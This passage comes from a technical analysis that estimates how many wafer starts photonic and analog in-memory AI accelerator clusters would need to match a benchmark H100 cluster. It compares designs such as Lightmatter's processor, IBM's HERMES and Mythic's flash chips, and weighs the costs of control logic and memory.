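Working crossbars are also far smaller. *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (Kovaios, Roumpos and colleagues, 2026) describes a silicon crossbar that uses several wavelengths and reaches 0.96 TOPS. In a test on the Iris dataset, a textbook exercise in telling three species of flower apart, it classified 93.3% correctly at up to 30 billion symbols a second on each of four channels, but only 83.3% at 60 billion. Running the chip faster to raise throughput may therefore reduce its accuracy.

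### The area around the optics

In a complete processor, the electronics can take up more room than the optics. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *LightMat-HP* for a design aimed at high precision. They first built a bench prototype from two commercial modulators and used it to multiply random whole numbers. The average error was 7.8% for 3-bit numbers and 16% for 7-bit ones. They concluded that such hardware works best at 5 bits or fewer.

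The prototype splits each 10-bit number into two 5-bit halves. Its optics multiply each half of one number by each half of the other, and digital circuits shift the four products into place and add them. This kept the error of long sums below 0.75%. But higher precision reduces throughput, because a 10-bit multiplication takes four optical multiplications and a 20-bit one takes sixteen.

The team then simulated a full processor with 400 modulators and converters that take 97 billion samples a second. They scaled its electronic parts to a 7 nm process.

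| Part of LightMat-HP | Area (mm²) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-to-analog converters | 431 | 36% |
| Optical modulators | 345 | 29% |
| Analog-to-digital converters | 232 | 20% |
| Digital logic and control | 82 | 7% |
| Main memory | 74 | 6% |
| On-chip memory | 16 | 1% |
| Detectors and laser | 0.2 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 1,184 | |

The areas of the parts add up to 4 mm² less than the total that Gong and colleagues give, probably because the modulators' area is misprinted.

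The converters take up 56% of the area, nearly twice as much as the modulators. LightMat-HP reached 6.65 TOPS on its largest test, so it would take about 150 of them to match one H100. At a yield of 50%, the modulators alone would then need about 7,300 wafer starts a month. Each processor would also need about 760 mm² of 7 nm electronics, almost as much advanced silicon as an H100 contains, so using older fabs would not avoid the need for advanced ones.

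The comparison is somewhat unfair to LightMat-HP because it uses the design's throughput in simulation but the H100's peak throughput. If all its converters were always busy, LightMat-HP would reach about 19 TOPS, and 51 processors would match one H100. Even then, the photonic cluster would need far more 7 nm silicon than the GPU cluster contains.

Other ways of handling the conversion also take up area. *Green Light* (2026) models photonic accelerators that represent numbers as random streams of bits. This saves energy but makes the dies 4.3 to 4.6 times larger, because the circuits that produce and combine the streams take up more room than the converters they replace. One design grew from 283 to 1,278 mm², well beyond the area a lithography machine can expose at once.

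### Smaller and faster optics

The most promising hardware so far combines the crossbar's economy with much higher speed. *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip built with a 256 × 256 grid of units, each smaller than 0.0064 mm², which is under a third of the area of Lightmatter's. The paper reports 1,000 to 6,000 TOPS at 6-bit accuracy, depending on the speed, and describes using the system to generate text with a 500-million-parameter language model.

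The higher throughput figure is the product of 256 × 100 working units and a speed of up to 128 billion symbols a second. Feeding independent data to all 256 rows and 100 columns at once would require 356 transmitters, but the system has 64, so the team probably tested the units in groups and added up the results. The team reports accuracy of up to 7 bits with 8 × 8 channels running in parallel at 120 billion symbols a second, which is about 15 TOPS.

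The transmitters are another obstacle because they use thin-film lithium niobate, which ordinary silicon lines don't make. This crystal's optical properties change quickly in an electric field. At 1,000 TOPS per chip, a cluster that meets the 8-bit target would need about 97,000 chips and 34 million transmitters.

The manufacturing result is encouraging, though. Hamerly, who works at the Berkeley company Opticore and co-wrote the earlier paper, reported in *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (2026) that every component worked across the 256 × 100 detector channels. Zero failures among 25,600 units is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 8,500. At that rate, a full 256 × 256 grid would have about eight dead units, which a designer might be able to work around.

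Engineers have built large grids, such as Lightmatter's 128 × 128 cores and the 256 × 256 chip, although splitting the light more ways requires a stronger laser or lower precision. Some researchers nevertheless doubt that large grids can work, and Jahannia and colleagues argue for tiles of only 4 × 4 because light fades at every step. Each interferometer loses 0.2 to 0.5 decibels, and splitting a beam 16 ways leaves each branch 12 decibels weaker, or about a sixteenth as bright. They estimate that a chip without amplifiers can tolerate a total loss of 15 to 20 decibels. Their argument is strong for meshes, where light passes through many interferometers in a row, but weaker for grids in which each beam passes through only a few elements.

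Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, Texas, is developing modulators from metasurfaces, which are surfaces patterned with structures smaller than the wavelength of light. It says they are about 10,000 times smaller than conventional modulators, a claim about one component and not a complete processor. Even if that is right, the number of wafers would not fall by the same factor. Removing LightMat-HP's modulators altogether would reduce its area by only 29%. Tiny modulators help much more in a crossbar, where thousands of crossings can share a few hundred converters.

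Researchers can already design very small optics for a fixed task. Zhu and colleagues list a matrix-multiplying unit that fits into 4.8 × 2.88 micrometres, over a thousand times smaller than one of Lightmatter's units. But the device is passive and its shape determines the matrix, so the fab would have to make a new chip for every change to the model.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The table assumes 300 mm wafers, a 50% yield and a 12-month build time for every design. It counts the tensor cores or optical dies and leaves out separate control chips, except for the crossbar, whose area includes the electronics.

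| Estimate | Basis | What exists | Wafers | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Zhou and colleagues' grid at 1,000 TOPS, 8-bit target | Full grid, with 64 of 356 transmitters | 3,200 | 270 |
| Fairly low | Zhu and colleagues' crossbar at the A100's density, 8-bit target | Simulation | 4,500 | 375 |
| Middle | Lightmatter's processor, 16-bit target | Working processor | 36,000 | 3,000 |
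| Fairly high | LightMat-HP's modulators, 16-bit target | Simulation and a bench prototype | 88,000 | 7,300 |
| High | Lightmatter's processor, 8-bit target, half the H100's utilisation | Working processor | 145,000 | 12,000 |

The low estimate assumes the largest die that a lithography machine can expose and treats 6-bit results as good enough for 8-bit work. If the chip had to split its numbers as LightMat-HP does, the cluster would need four times as many wafers, or about 1,100 a month. If the chip instead sustained its highest reported speed, and 6 bits were enough, the cluster would need about 40 a month.

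The high estimate assumes that photonic processors achieve half as large a share of their peak performance as H100s do. This is plausible because, in simulations by Jahannia and colleagues, the arrangement of the photonic tiles alone changed utilisation by up to a factor of six.

The middle estimate deserves the most weight because it is based on hardware that has run real networks. It is about 32 times the 95 wafer starts a month that the GPU cluster needs. For a cluster the size of Colossus 2, it would rise to about 66,000 wafer starts a month.

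Photonic processors compare less favorably with digital chips from older fabs. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which entered service in 2015, is a 28 nm chip that performs 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second on no more than 331 mm². On the same assumptions, a cluster of these chips would meet the 8-bit target with about 1,000 wafer starts a month, while Lightmatter's processor would need 6,000. The TPU has far too little memory bandwidth for today's language models, but a photonic processor would also need new memory. Considering only wafer use, a country with a 28 nm line would do better to make digital chips than to copy the best photonic processor shown running standard networks.

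## Wafers needed for an analog in-memory cluster

An analog in-memory cluster has to match the benchmark's throughput and store every weight of the model in its cells. Whichever requirement needs more chips sets the size of the cluster.

### Throughput of IBM's 64-core chip

The best-documented chip of this kind is HERMES, a 144 mm² IBM research chip with 64 cores, which Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues describe in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022). Each core holds a 256 × 256 grid of weights in phase-change memory, whose material conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. The chip sets a weight by adjusting how much of the material is in each state. Each weight uses four devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones.

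Every output line has its own converter, so a core multiplies by its whole grid in one step. The chip's peak throughput follows directly:

throughput = 2 × weights on the chip / time to use them all once

HERMES holds 4.19 million weights. In its fast mode it uses them all in 133 nanoseconds, which gives 63.1 TOPS. In its accurate mode it handles the four combinations of positive and negative inputs and weights one after another, which takes 520 nanoseconds and gives 16.1 TOPS. All the accuracy results come from the slower mode, so 16.1 TOPS is the figure to use. The inputs and outputs have 8 bits, so the target is 99 million TOPS:

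99 million / 16.1 = 6.1 million chips

A 300 mm wafer holds about 435 gross dies of this size. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the density used in the photonic estimates, the yield is 75%. The cluster would need about 18,800 wafers, or 1,570 wafer starts a month for a year. The fast mode would reduce that to 400 a month if it were accurate enough.

Even 16.1 TOPS is a little high. After each multiplication, a digital unit in the core rescales the 256 results one at a time. At the unit's top clock speed of 400 MHz, this takes 640 nanoseconds, longer than the multiplication itself in either mode. Under a steady stream of work, the rescaling would limit the chip to about 13 TOPS and raise the requirement to about 1,900 wafer starts a month.

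The weights are also less precise than the inputs. Le Gallo and colleagues measured errors equivalent to those of a digital chip with between 3 and 4 bits per weight. HERMES correctly classified 92.81% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test with small pictures, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software. The team had trained that network to tolerate noise, and it has only 1.9 million weights. A larger model that needed 8-bit weights would have to split each weight between two arrays, which would double the number of chips.

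### The penalty for an older node

HERMES is a 14 nm chip, which is not a mature node. IBM bought the wafers from a foundry and added the phase-change memory at its laboratory in Albany, New York. The memory devices would work just as well on an older node, but the multiplying circuits, including their converters, cover only 41 of the chip's 144 mm². Much of the rest is digital logic and communication links, which would take up more area on an older node.

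As a rule of thumb, the same logic takes about twice as much area at 28 nm as at 14 nm, and about four times as much at 40 nm. If the whole design grew at that rate, a die of the same size would hold half as many cores at 28 nm and a quarter as many at 40 nm. The cluster would then need about 3,100 wafer starts a month at 28 nm or 6,300 at 40 nm. A slower clock would raise both figures.

Le Gallo and colleagues compare HERMES with five chips from other groups, which allows a rough check. The table estimates how many wafers HERMES and four of the others would need to reach the benchmark, assuming the same defect density and 300 mm wafers for each. It leaves out the fifth, a 16 nm chip that has to keep a network's weights in a separate memory and load them in parts.

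| Memory | Node | Die area (mm²) | TOPS | TOPS/mm² | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change (HERMES, accurate mode) | 14 nm | 144 | 16.1 | 0.11 | 1,570 |
| Flash (Mythic) | 40 nm | 190 | 16.6 | 0.087 | 2,240 |
| Phase-change | 40 nm | 18 | 0.475 | 0.026 | 4,800 |
| Resistive | 22 nm | 6 | 0.034 | 0.0056 | 21,500 |
| Resistive | 130 nm | 159 | 0.754 | 0.0047 | 38,000 |

The wafer count for the 40 nm phase-change chip falls between the two estimates for HERMES on a coarser node, so the rule of thumb looks reasonable. But design matters at least as much as the node. The 22 nm chip needs almost ten times as many wafers as the 40 nm flash chip because it stores each bit of a weight in a separate cell and can read only a few rows at once, though this also makes it more precise.

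The densities in the table are throughput divided by the area of the whole die. By that measure, HERMES is about four times as dense as the 40 nm phase-change chip. Le Gallo and colleagues report that HERMES is more than 15 times as dense as earlier resistive-memory chips, but they count only the area of its multiplying circuits, while their figures for the earlier chips match throughput divided by the area of the whole die.

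### Mythic's flash chip

The flash chip in the table, the M1076 from the American company Mythic, is the more relevant precedent for a country with older fabs. It is a commercial product aimed at cameras and other devices outside data centres. It has 76 tiles, each with a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 flash cells, and stores almost 80 million weights. According to IEEE's *Feed Your Mind*, the chip has 19,456 converters. That is 256 per tile, so four columns share each converter.

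The M1076 therefore reaches almost the same throughput as HERMES. It holds 19 times as many weights but takes 18 times as long, about 9.6 microseconds, to use them all once. Every analog design has this trade-off. Sharing each converter among more cells leaves room for more weights, but each weight is used fewer times per second.

At 16.6 TOPS each, 6 million of these chips would meet the benchmark. A wafer holds about 324 gross dies, of which 68% would work, so the cluster would take about 27,000 wafers, or 2,240 wafer starts a month. Mythic's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* gives up to 25 TOPS per chip, which would reduce the requirement to about 1,490 wafer starts a month.

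A Mythic cluster would take a little over a third of the 6,000 monthly wafer starts that Lightmatter's photonic processor needs for the same 8-bit target, and about twice as many as Google's 28 nm digital TPU from 2015 would need. On arithmetic alone, analog memory doesn't beat ordinary digital logic from an older fab, so its advantage has to come from storing the weights.

### What chips from 2025 and 2026 add

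In October 2025, Peking University researchers reported the most widely covered recent result, a chip made of resistive memory, in which a voltage changes how easily each cell conducts. Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* reported that it could outperform GPUs such as the H100 by as much as 1,000 times while using about a hundredth of the energy. Peking University was more cautious, saying the design could reach 1,000 times the H100's processing rate with future improvements.

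The chip inverts matrices, a task mobile networks perform to separate the signals of many antennas. One circuit quickly produces an approximate answer, and another refines it over several rounds until it is precise. This is a real advance on imprecision, analog computing's oldest weakness. But a digital processor needs on the order of *n*³ operations to invert an *n* × *n* matrix and only *n*² to multiply a vector by one, so an analog circuit can save far more work on inversion. Running a language model consists almost entirely of such multiplication. The factor of 1,000 therefore can't go into the wafer calculation, nor can speed-ups for the AX100, the Chinese equation solver unveiled in November 2026.

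The researchers made the chip with a commercial production process. This supports the claim that ordinary fabs can produce analog resistive memory, but it does not support an estimate of how many wafers a language model would need.

Mythic is targeting language models. Mythic (2025) announced in December 2025 that it had raised $125 million and that its chips would support models of more than a trillion weights in data centres. Mythic's *ANALOG ERA, sCALED UP* describes Vanguard, which the company plans to sell from 2027. Vanguard joins a 28 nm analog die with 30 million cells and 4,096 converters to a digital die made on TSMC's 5 nm process. Mythic gives no die area or throughput there, so the wafer count is unknown. Although Mythic specialises in mature-node analog chips, it evidently expects to need advanced logic beside them for language models.

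Mythic also says that 1,024 or more of its chiplets, small dies that work together in one system, can form an engine for language models. If each had Vanguard's 30 million cells, 1,024 chiplets would hold at most 31 billion weights. A trillion-weight model would need about 33,000 chiplets.

### Storing a trillion weights

The storage requirement can be estimated from the size of a memory cell:

weights per wafer = usable area × array share / (cells per weight × cell area)

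The array share is the part of each die made up of memory cells. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* (Ielmini and Pedretti, 2025) identifies microcontrollers, the small processors inside cars and appliances, as a main use for this kind of embedded memory. Foundries therefore design its cells to be compact. At 28 nm, such a cell occupies very roughly 0.04 µm², and an analog weight needs at least two cells, one for each sign.

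On dies of 144 mm², a 300 mm wafer has about 62,700 mm² of whole chips, or 47,000 mm² after a 75% yield. If cells cover 30% of each die, a wafer holds about 176 billion weights:

47,000 mm² × 0.3 / (2 × 0.04 µm²) ≈ 176 billion

A trillion-weight model would fit on about six wafers, or 1,850 chips. Patel and Singh report that the largest models have about a trillion weights or more, although developers seldom publish exact numbers.

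Scaling up from a working system gives a very different estimate. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) put a standard speech-transcription network with 45 million weights on five of IBM's phase-change chips. At that rate, one copy of a trillion-weight model needs 111,000 chips, or 340 wafers if the dies are about as large as those of HERMES.

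| Basis | Weights per chip | Chips per copy | Wafers per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm foundry cell, 30% array share | 540 million | 1,850 | 6 |
| M1076, 40 nm | 80 million | 12,500 | 57 |
| IBM's speech system, 14 nm | 9 million | 111,000 | 340 |
| HERMES, 14 nm | 4.2 million | 238,000 | 730 |

The speech system needs 60 times as many chips as an estimate based on the foundry cell would give, even though it uses a finer node. This is partly because its chips were only half full. Each could hold 17.8 million weights at two devices per weight, but held 9 million on average. A network's layers don't divide neatly into tiles of a fixed size, and the last of the five chips held only about 1.8 million weights. The researchers also used four devices per weight in the layers most sensitive to noise. The second pair holds the same weight with its sign reversed, and multiplying by both pairs cancels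 fixed errors in the surrounding circuits.

This accounts for a factor of two, and the area around each device accounts for the remaining factor of 30. If the die measures 144 mm², it has about 4 µm² for each of its 35 million devices, compared with 0.13 µm² in the calculation from the foundry cell.

Some of that space goes to larger transistors. HERMES writes its phase-change devices with pulses of up to 700 microamps, and a transistor that can carry that much current is much bigger than a logic transistor. Resistive memory has a similar problem because each new cell needs an unusually high voltage once, to create its conducting path. Ielmini and Pedretti explain that this voltage determines the size of the transistors that select the cells.

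The other cause is that an analog chip gets its speed from using a whole grid of cells at once, which requires converters for every tile and circuits to drive the inputs and write the weights. A microcontroller reads its memory a few words at a time, so thousands of cells can share one small reading circuit. Even Mythic, whose product has to store as much as possible, needs ten times as many wafers as the foundry cell size would imply. If its flash cells measure about 0.08 µm², they cover only 3 to 7% of the die, depending on whether a weight takes one cell or two. An array share of 30% is therefore very optimistic, and 57 wafers per copy is more realistic for a mature node.

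Stacking cells vertically might change this. Mythic's *New Products* describes Mead, a chip in development based on 3D NAND, the memory in solid-state drives, which stacks 300 or more layers of cells. Mythic says a fingernail-sized Mead chip will hold 175 billion weights, so six chips could hold a trillion. But layers in such a stack normally share their reading circuits, so adding layers increases storage without increasing throughput. Mead is meant for consumer devices, where one user waits for one answer and low throughput matters less.

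### Which limit governs

The benchmark cluster needs far more chips for throughput than for storage. The 6 million M1076 chips that match 99 million TOPS would hold about 475 copies of a trillion-weight model, and the 6.1 million HERMES chips would hold 26. The cluster would have to run many copies, or many smaller models, to keep its chips busy.

Keeping the arrays busy is harder than keeping a GPU busy. A token passes through a model's layers in order, so in a model with 100 layers of equal size, one user's token occupies about 1% of the arrays at a time. Some large models also split their layers into groups of weights called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Patel and Singh give the example of Mixtral, which uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights for any one token, though all the weights must stay in memory. The chips that hold the other experts are idle unless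 they are processing other users' tokens.

The analog chip compares better when a cluster generates answers, because memory bandwidth then limits the GPU, while the analog chip has no weights to fetch. The M1076 uses all 80 million of its weights every 9.6 microseconds. To do the same, a digital chip with 8-bit weights would have to read 8.3 trillion bytes a second, about 2.5 times the H100's bandwidth. If each GPU in the benchmark read its weights for only one user at a time, about 20,000 M1076 chips could match the whole cluster. Making them would take 91 wafers, fewer than a tenth as many as the GPU baseline.

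GPUs normally serve users in batches, though, and the number of analog chips needed to match them rises in proportion to batch size. Matching a batch of 50 users would take about a million M1076 chips, or 380 wafer starts a month. At about 295 users per batch, the H100 reaches its peak rate and the requirement returns to 2,240 wafer starts a month.

Storage determines the chip count only at the low end of this range. One copy of the model takes 238,000 HERMES chips, more than throughput requires until the GPUs are serving about a dozen users per batch. One copy takes 12,500 M1076 chips, so throughput determines the count even with a single user.

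Analog chips therefore have the greatest advantage over GPUs when GPUs can't form large batches, for example because few people use a model or each user needs an answer very quickly. Most of that advantage disappears in large public services, where batches are big.

| Estimate | Basis | Wafers | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, answers only | M1076, GPUs serving 50 users per batch | 4,600 | 380 |
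| Fairly low | M1076 at Mythic's figure of 25 TOPS | 17,900 | 1,490 |
| Middle | M1076 at 16.6 TOPS | 27,000 | 2,240 |
| Fairly high | HERMES design moved to 28 nm | 37,700 | 3,100 |
| High | HERMES design moved to 40 nm | 75,400 | 6,300 |

The middle estimate is about 24 times the GPU baseline, or about 49,000 wafer starts a month for a cluster to match Colossus 2. It is based on a complete chip made at a mature node, although nobody has shown that chip running a large language model. All the estimates assume that a wafer line can add the memory cells to its logic process, which most mature-node lines cannot do.

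### Fixed weights and slow writes

Writing an analog weight takes much longer than using it. HERMES sends a pulse to a device, reads the result, adjusts the next pulse and repeats this up to 30 times until the value is close enough. Based on the sum of the pulse and read times that Le Gallo and colleagues give, a core could need roughly 20 milliseconds to write all its weights. It could do about 40,000 matrix multiplications in that time.

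A cluster can tolerate this delay when it installs a new model, but it can't swap weights in and out during a calculation. Ambrogio and colleagues conclude that a system like theirs has to load every weight before it starts work, because the devices are slow to write and eventually wear out. The cluster therefore needs enough storage to hold all the weights at once, which sets its minimum size.

The stored values also drift. The speech system got 9.48% of words wrong on the first day and 9.89% after more than a week without reprogramming, compared with 7.45% for the software version. The researchers reduced the first-day figure to 9.26% by spreading the most sensitive layer over more rows of cells. These losses are small for transcription, but it is unclear whether a model with 20,000 times as many weights would tolerate such errors, since later layers in this network amplified errors from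 the early ones.

Fixed weights suit a cluster that runs finished models, except in attention, where the chip has to write new keys and values for every token and keep them for later tokens. Patel and Singh calculate that this KV cache takes 42.9 GB for a single user of LLaMA-3 70B with a context of 128,000 tokens. For GPT-3, an older design, a cache of that length would take 618 GB, more than the model's own weights.

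Phase-change cells would wear out quickly in this role. If a cache holds the latest 1,024 tokens and a new one arrives every 5 microseconds, each cell is rewritten about every 5 milliseconds. Jahannia and colleagues give phase-change material a lifetime of 1 million to 100 million writes, so the cells would last from about 1.5 hours to 6 days.

### Gain cells for attention

One option is to keep the weights in non-volatile memory and use a different kind of cell for attention. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) proposes gain cells, which store a value as charge on a capacitor. A separate transistor turns the capacitor's voltage into a current, so reading a cell doesn't erase it. Gain cells are quick to write and withstand many more writes than phase-change or resistive memory.

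The design has two grids of gain cells. The first holds the keys and multiplies them by the query, which arrives as pulses of varying length. A circuit collects the resulting currents and converts them directly back into pulses, which drive the second grid, which holds the values. The signal stays analog between the two grids, so the design avoids the large converters that take up much of the area in other designs. It replaces softmax, which needs a sum over all the tokens, with a simpler function that each output line can apply separately.

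This makes the hardware incompatible with existing models, so Leroux and colleagues wrote a procedure to adapt them. The adapted model performed about as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In simulation, the design cut the delay of the attention step by up to a factor of 100 compared with GPUs. That figure doesn't cover the rest of the model, and no one has yet built the chip.

Silicon gain cells hold their charge for only about 5 milliseconds. The model would have to process about 200,000 tokens a second to fill a 1,024-token window before the oldest token fades, or else the chip must keep rewriting the cells. Cells with transistors made from certain metal oxides can hold their charge for seconds, but a fab would need an extra process to make them.

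Area is a bigger obstacle for a large cluster. Each gain cell measures about 1 µm², and the LLaMA-3 cache for one user with a 128,000-token context contains about 21 billion numbers. Storing that cache would take 21,500 mm² of cells, nearly a third of a 300 mm wafer. Leroux and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the most recent tokens in each layer. With a 1,024-token window, the same model would need about 170 mm² per user, which is manageable but still requires one large die for every active conversation. Models designed for long contexts would have to give up much of their direct access to earlier text or store the older part of the cache in conventional memory.

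### Training on resistive memory

Training is harder than attention because it changes the weights repeatedly, by very small amounts. Pyo (2026), in *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware*, lists the main difficulties with resistive memory. Equal pulses don't produce equal changes, an upward pulse may have a larger effect than a downward one, results vary between devices and between writes, and endurance is limited. In ordinary training, the difference between upward and downward pulses pulls each weight towards the value where their effects are equal, even if another value would fit the data better.

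*Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) tests a method designed to cope with such devices. One analog array collects the proposed weight changes and another holds the weights. A digital store adds up the changes and sends a pulse to the weights only when the total passes a threshold, so the weights need far fewer writes.

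The array that collects the changes has an unknown offset *o*, which would otherwise build up along with the true change *g*. The method periodically reverses the sign of the inputs, so that the array records *o* + *g* in one phase and *o* − *g* in the next. Subtracting one from the other removes the offset:

(*o* + *g*) − (*o* − *g*) = 2*g*

It also measures each change against a running average of the device's recent state instead of a fixed reference, which speeds up learning when the offset is large.

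Lee and colleagues built the array at 130 nm, well within the range of mature fabs, and its cells kept their values for six months. In their experiment, weights in the array converged on target values with a final loss of 0.005. The team didn't train a neural network on data, so the result is several steps away from training even a small language model.

The method also needs a lot of silicon because each cell has four transistors instead of the usual one, making it about four times as large, although Lee and colleagues expect finer nodes to reduce this penalty. Each weight needs at least three of these cells, one to collect changes, one to store the weight and one to hold its reference value. The three cells take up about six times the area of the two ordinary cells assumed for running a finished model. On the optimistic foundry-cell calculation, a trillion-weight model would then need about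 34 wafers per copy instead of six, plus a digital memory with an entry for every weight. For now, a mature-node analog cluster could run models already trained on digital chips but could not replace the digital cluster used for training.

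## Logic chips, memory, lasers and packaging

The 3.02 million tensor cores in the middle photonic estimate can't run a model by themselves. Each processor also needs control chips, memory and laser light, and a factory has to join the parts and calibrate them. An analog in-memory cluster doesn't need lasers, but it still needs digital logic and some conventional memory.

### Control dies for Lightmatter's processor

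These machines use light for little besides multiplication. *An Electro-Photonic System for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (Demirkiran, Eris et al., 2021) explains that no practical optical memory exists and that the non-linear steps between a network's layers, such as softmax, are very hard to do with light. Those steps make up less than a tenth of the operations, but they can still delay the rest. In the paper's simulation of the language model BERT-large, doing them during the multiplications instead of afterwards cut the delay by up to 43%.

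Lightmatter uses two 12 nm control dies per package for this work, so 755,000 processors need 1.51 million dies. The company has said little about these dies. Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena, notes in heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* that Lightmatter does not fully disclose its system. The size of the dies therefore has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

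The package's transistor count and stacking both suggest that each control die is very large, between 700 and 858 mm². The package has 50 billion transistors. If the four tensor cores are 90 nm chips, they could hold only a few billion of these, which leaves almost 25 billion for each control die. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm GPU from 2017, has 21.1 billion transistors on 815 mm². At that density a control die would measure about 965 mm², more than the 858 mm² exposure limit, so Lightmatter must pack its transistors more tightly, as chips with a lot of on-chip memory usually do. If two tensor cores are stacked over each control die, that die has to cover about 700 mm².

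At 800 mm², about 65 gross dies fit on a 300 mm wafer. With the 70% yield assumed for the H100 and a 12-month build:

1.51 million / (65 × 0.70 × 12) ≈ 2,800 wafer starts per month

The control dies would need 2,400 to 3,000 wafers a month, depending on die size, compared with 95 for the GPU cluster. These are FinFET wafers, which US rules treat as advanced. The dies would have a total area of about 1,200 square metres, which is more than that of the tensor cores they serve and about 30 times that of the GPUs they replace.

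That many 12 nm wafers would be better used to make V100 GPUs. Each V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so about 396,000 would match the benchmark's throughput. Making them would take about 740 wafer starts a month. The wafers for Lightmatter's control dies alone could make enough V100s for nearly four benchmark clusters, although those GPUs would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

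Chemnitz gives a higher speed estimate, calculating that the processor performs about as well as an H100. At that speed, the cluster would need only 100,000 control dies, or about 180 wafer starts a month. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the published 65.5 TOPS, which is a fifteenth of the H100's rate.

The processors also need host CPUs. Lightmatter puts up to eight processors in a server with two Intel Xeon CPUs, so the cluster would have about 94,000 servers and 189,000 Xeons. A GPU cluster with the usual two host CPUs for every eight GPUs needs 12,500 CPUs.

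### Control logic at 28 nm

The Next Platform describes an earlier version of the processor, called Envise, as having 500 MB of on-chip memory and 256 small processor cores. SRAM, the usual kind of on-chip memory, uses six transistors per bit, so 500 MB needs 24 billion transistors. If the later processor has a similar amount of memory, that memory accounts for about half of its transistors.

Demirkiran and colleagues, some of whom worked at Lightmatter, found that memory takes up an even larger share of the area in their ADEPT design, which has one 128 × 128 optical grid and 400 MB of SRAM. The SRAM takes up 86% of the 706 mm² total, the optical devices 7%, and the digital circuits for the non-linear steps about 1.5%.

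ADEPT's electronics use a 22 nm process with flat transistors, so a photonic processor does not need FinFETs. At 10 billion inputs a second, its grid would peak at 328 TOPS, and about 302,000 processors would meet the 8-bit target. Their electronics would require roughly 440 wafer starts a month. However, ADEPT is a simulated design, and it relies on interferometers with tiny moving parts, which lose much less light than ordinary interferometers.

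The best working example of mature control logic is PACE, whose 28 nm chip holds the logic, memory and control functions. PACE's inputs have only one bit each, which makes the chip's job easier. *A Mixed-Signal Photonic SRAM-based High-Speed Energy-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (Kaiser, Sunder and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that puts both optics and electronics on a single 45 nm process. It reaches 4.1 TOPS, so meeting the 8-bit target would take 24 million of these cores, even if they were precise enough.

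Speed probably wouldn't prevent Lightmatter's control dies from moving to 28 nm, because the tensor cores take a new input only every 2 nanoseconds. Designers can also run slow circuits in parallel, as ADEPT does by alternating between several copies of its digital units to match a 10 GHz optical grid. But the logic would take up more area. If it doubles in size at 28 nm, each package would need four full-size control dies instead of two, and the cluster would need about 5,500 wafer starts a month for control logic, nearly twice the number for the tensor cores.

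A designer could save much of this area by cutting the on-chip memory, but the processor would then have to fetch off-chip data more often. Demirkiran and colleagues criticise earlier photonic designs for having memories so small that the optics would sit idle while data is fetched.

Making the control logic at 28 nm looks feasible, but it makes a photonic or analog cluster compare worse with digital chips. For the 8-bit target, the control dies alone would take about 11,000 wafer starts a month at 28 nm. Meeting the entire target with Google's 2015 TPU, also a 28 nm chip, would take about 1,000 a month.

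### Memory outside the chip

*AI-on-Chip Systems* describes the memory wall as "not eliminated but relocated" in photonic accelerators, because the weights still come from electronic memory. If Lightmatter's processor used each weight only once, it would need 32.8 trillion new weights a second, one for each multiplication. At 8 bits each, that is nearly ten times the H100's memory bandwidth. The processor therefore has to reuse every weight on many inputs, as a GPU does.

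Lightmatter's demonstrations hardly tested this. The version of BERT it ran was BERT-tiny, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025). That model has about 4 million weights, few enough to stay on the chip.

To match the benchmark cluster's total memory capacity and bandwidth, each of the 755,000 photonic processors would need 5.3 GB and 222 GB per second, which is a modest requirement. Four chips of GDDR6, the memory on ordinary graphics cards, provide 8 GB and 256 GB per second. Seven chips of LPDDR5X, a phone memory that China's CXMT makes, would also provide enough bandwidth. The photonic cluster would need 3 million GDDR6 chips or 5.3 million LPDDR5X chips.

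The United States has restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024. A cluster of slow processors can get around that restriction by giving each processor a little ordinary memory. A cluster of old digital chips would have the same advantage, because it comes from low speed rather than from using light. The advantage also shrinks as photonic chips get faster. If the cluster used 97,000 of Zhou and colleagues' faster chips, each would need 1.7 trillion bytes a second to match the benchmark's bandwidth. That would take 27 GDDR6 chips or about three stacks of HBM. The designs that need the fewest wafers therefore depend most on the restricted memory.

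Ordinary server memory is too slow even for Lightmatter's processor. AI Business' *Claims it can beat Nvidia in major deep learning workloads* describes a planned Envise server with 16 photonic chips, two AMD host processors and 1 TB of DDR4. Together, the hosts can read about 410 GB per second, or 26 GB per second for each photonic chip. A cluster of 47,000 such servers would have almost 12 times the benchmark's memory capacity but about 12% of its bandwidth.

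Small memories also mean splitting a model into more pieces. Even GPUs have to split large models, because the weights at 8 bits exceed one GPU's HBM (Madhavan, 2026, *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects*). A trillion-weight model at 8 bits needs 13 H100s or 125 photonic processors with 8 GB each. All the processors have to exchange partial results at every layer, and time spent waiting lowers the share of peak throughput they reach.

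Optical links may help here. Patel and Singh describe a Celestial AI product that uses light to connect processors to memory elsewhere in the system. Marvell, which sells this kind of technology, calls HBM "expensive and capacity constrained" and argues for an extra tier of memory for AI. A GPU cluster could use the same links, so they give photonic computing no advantage over GPUs.

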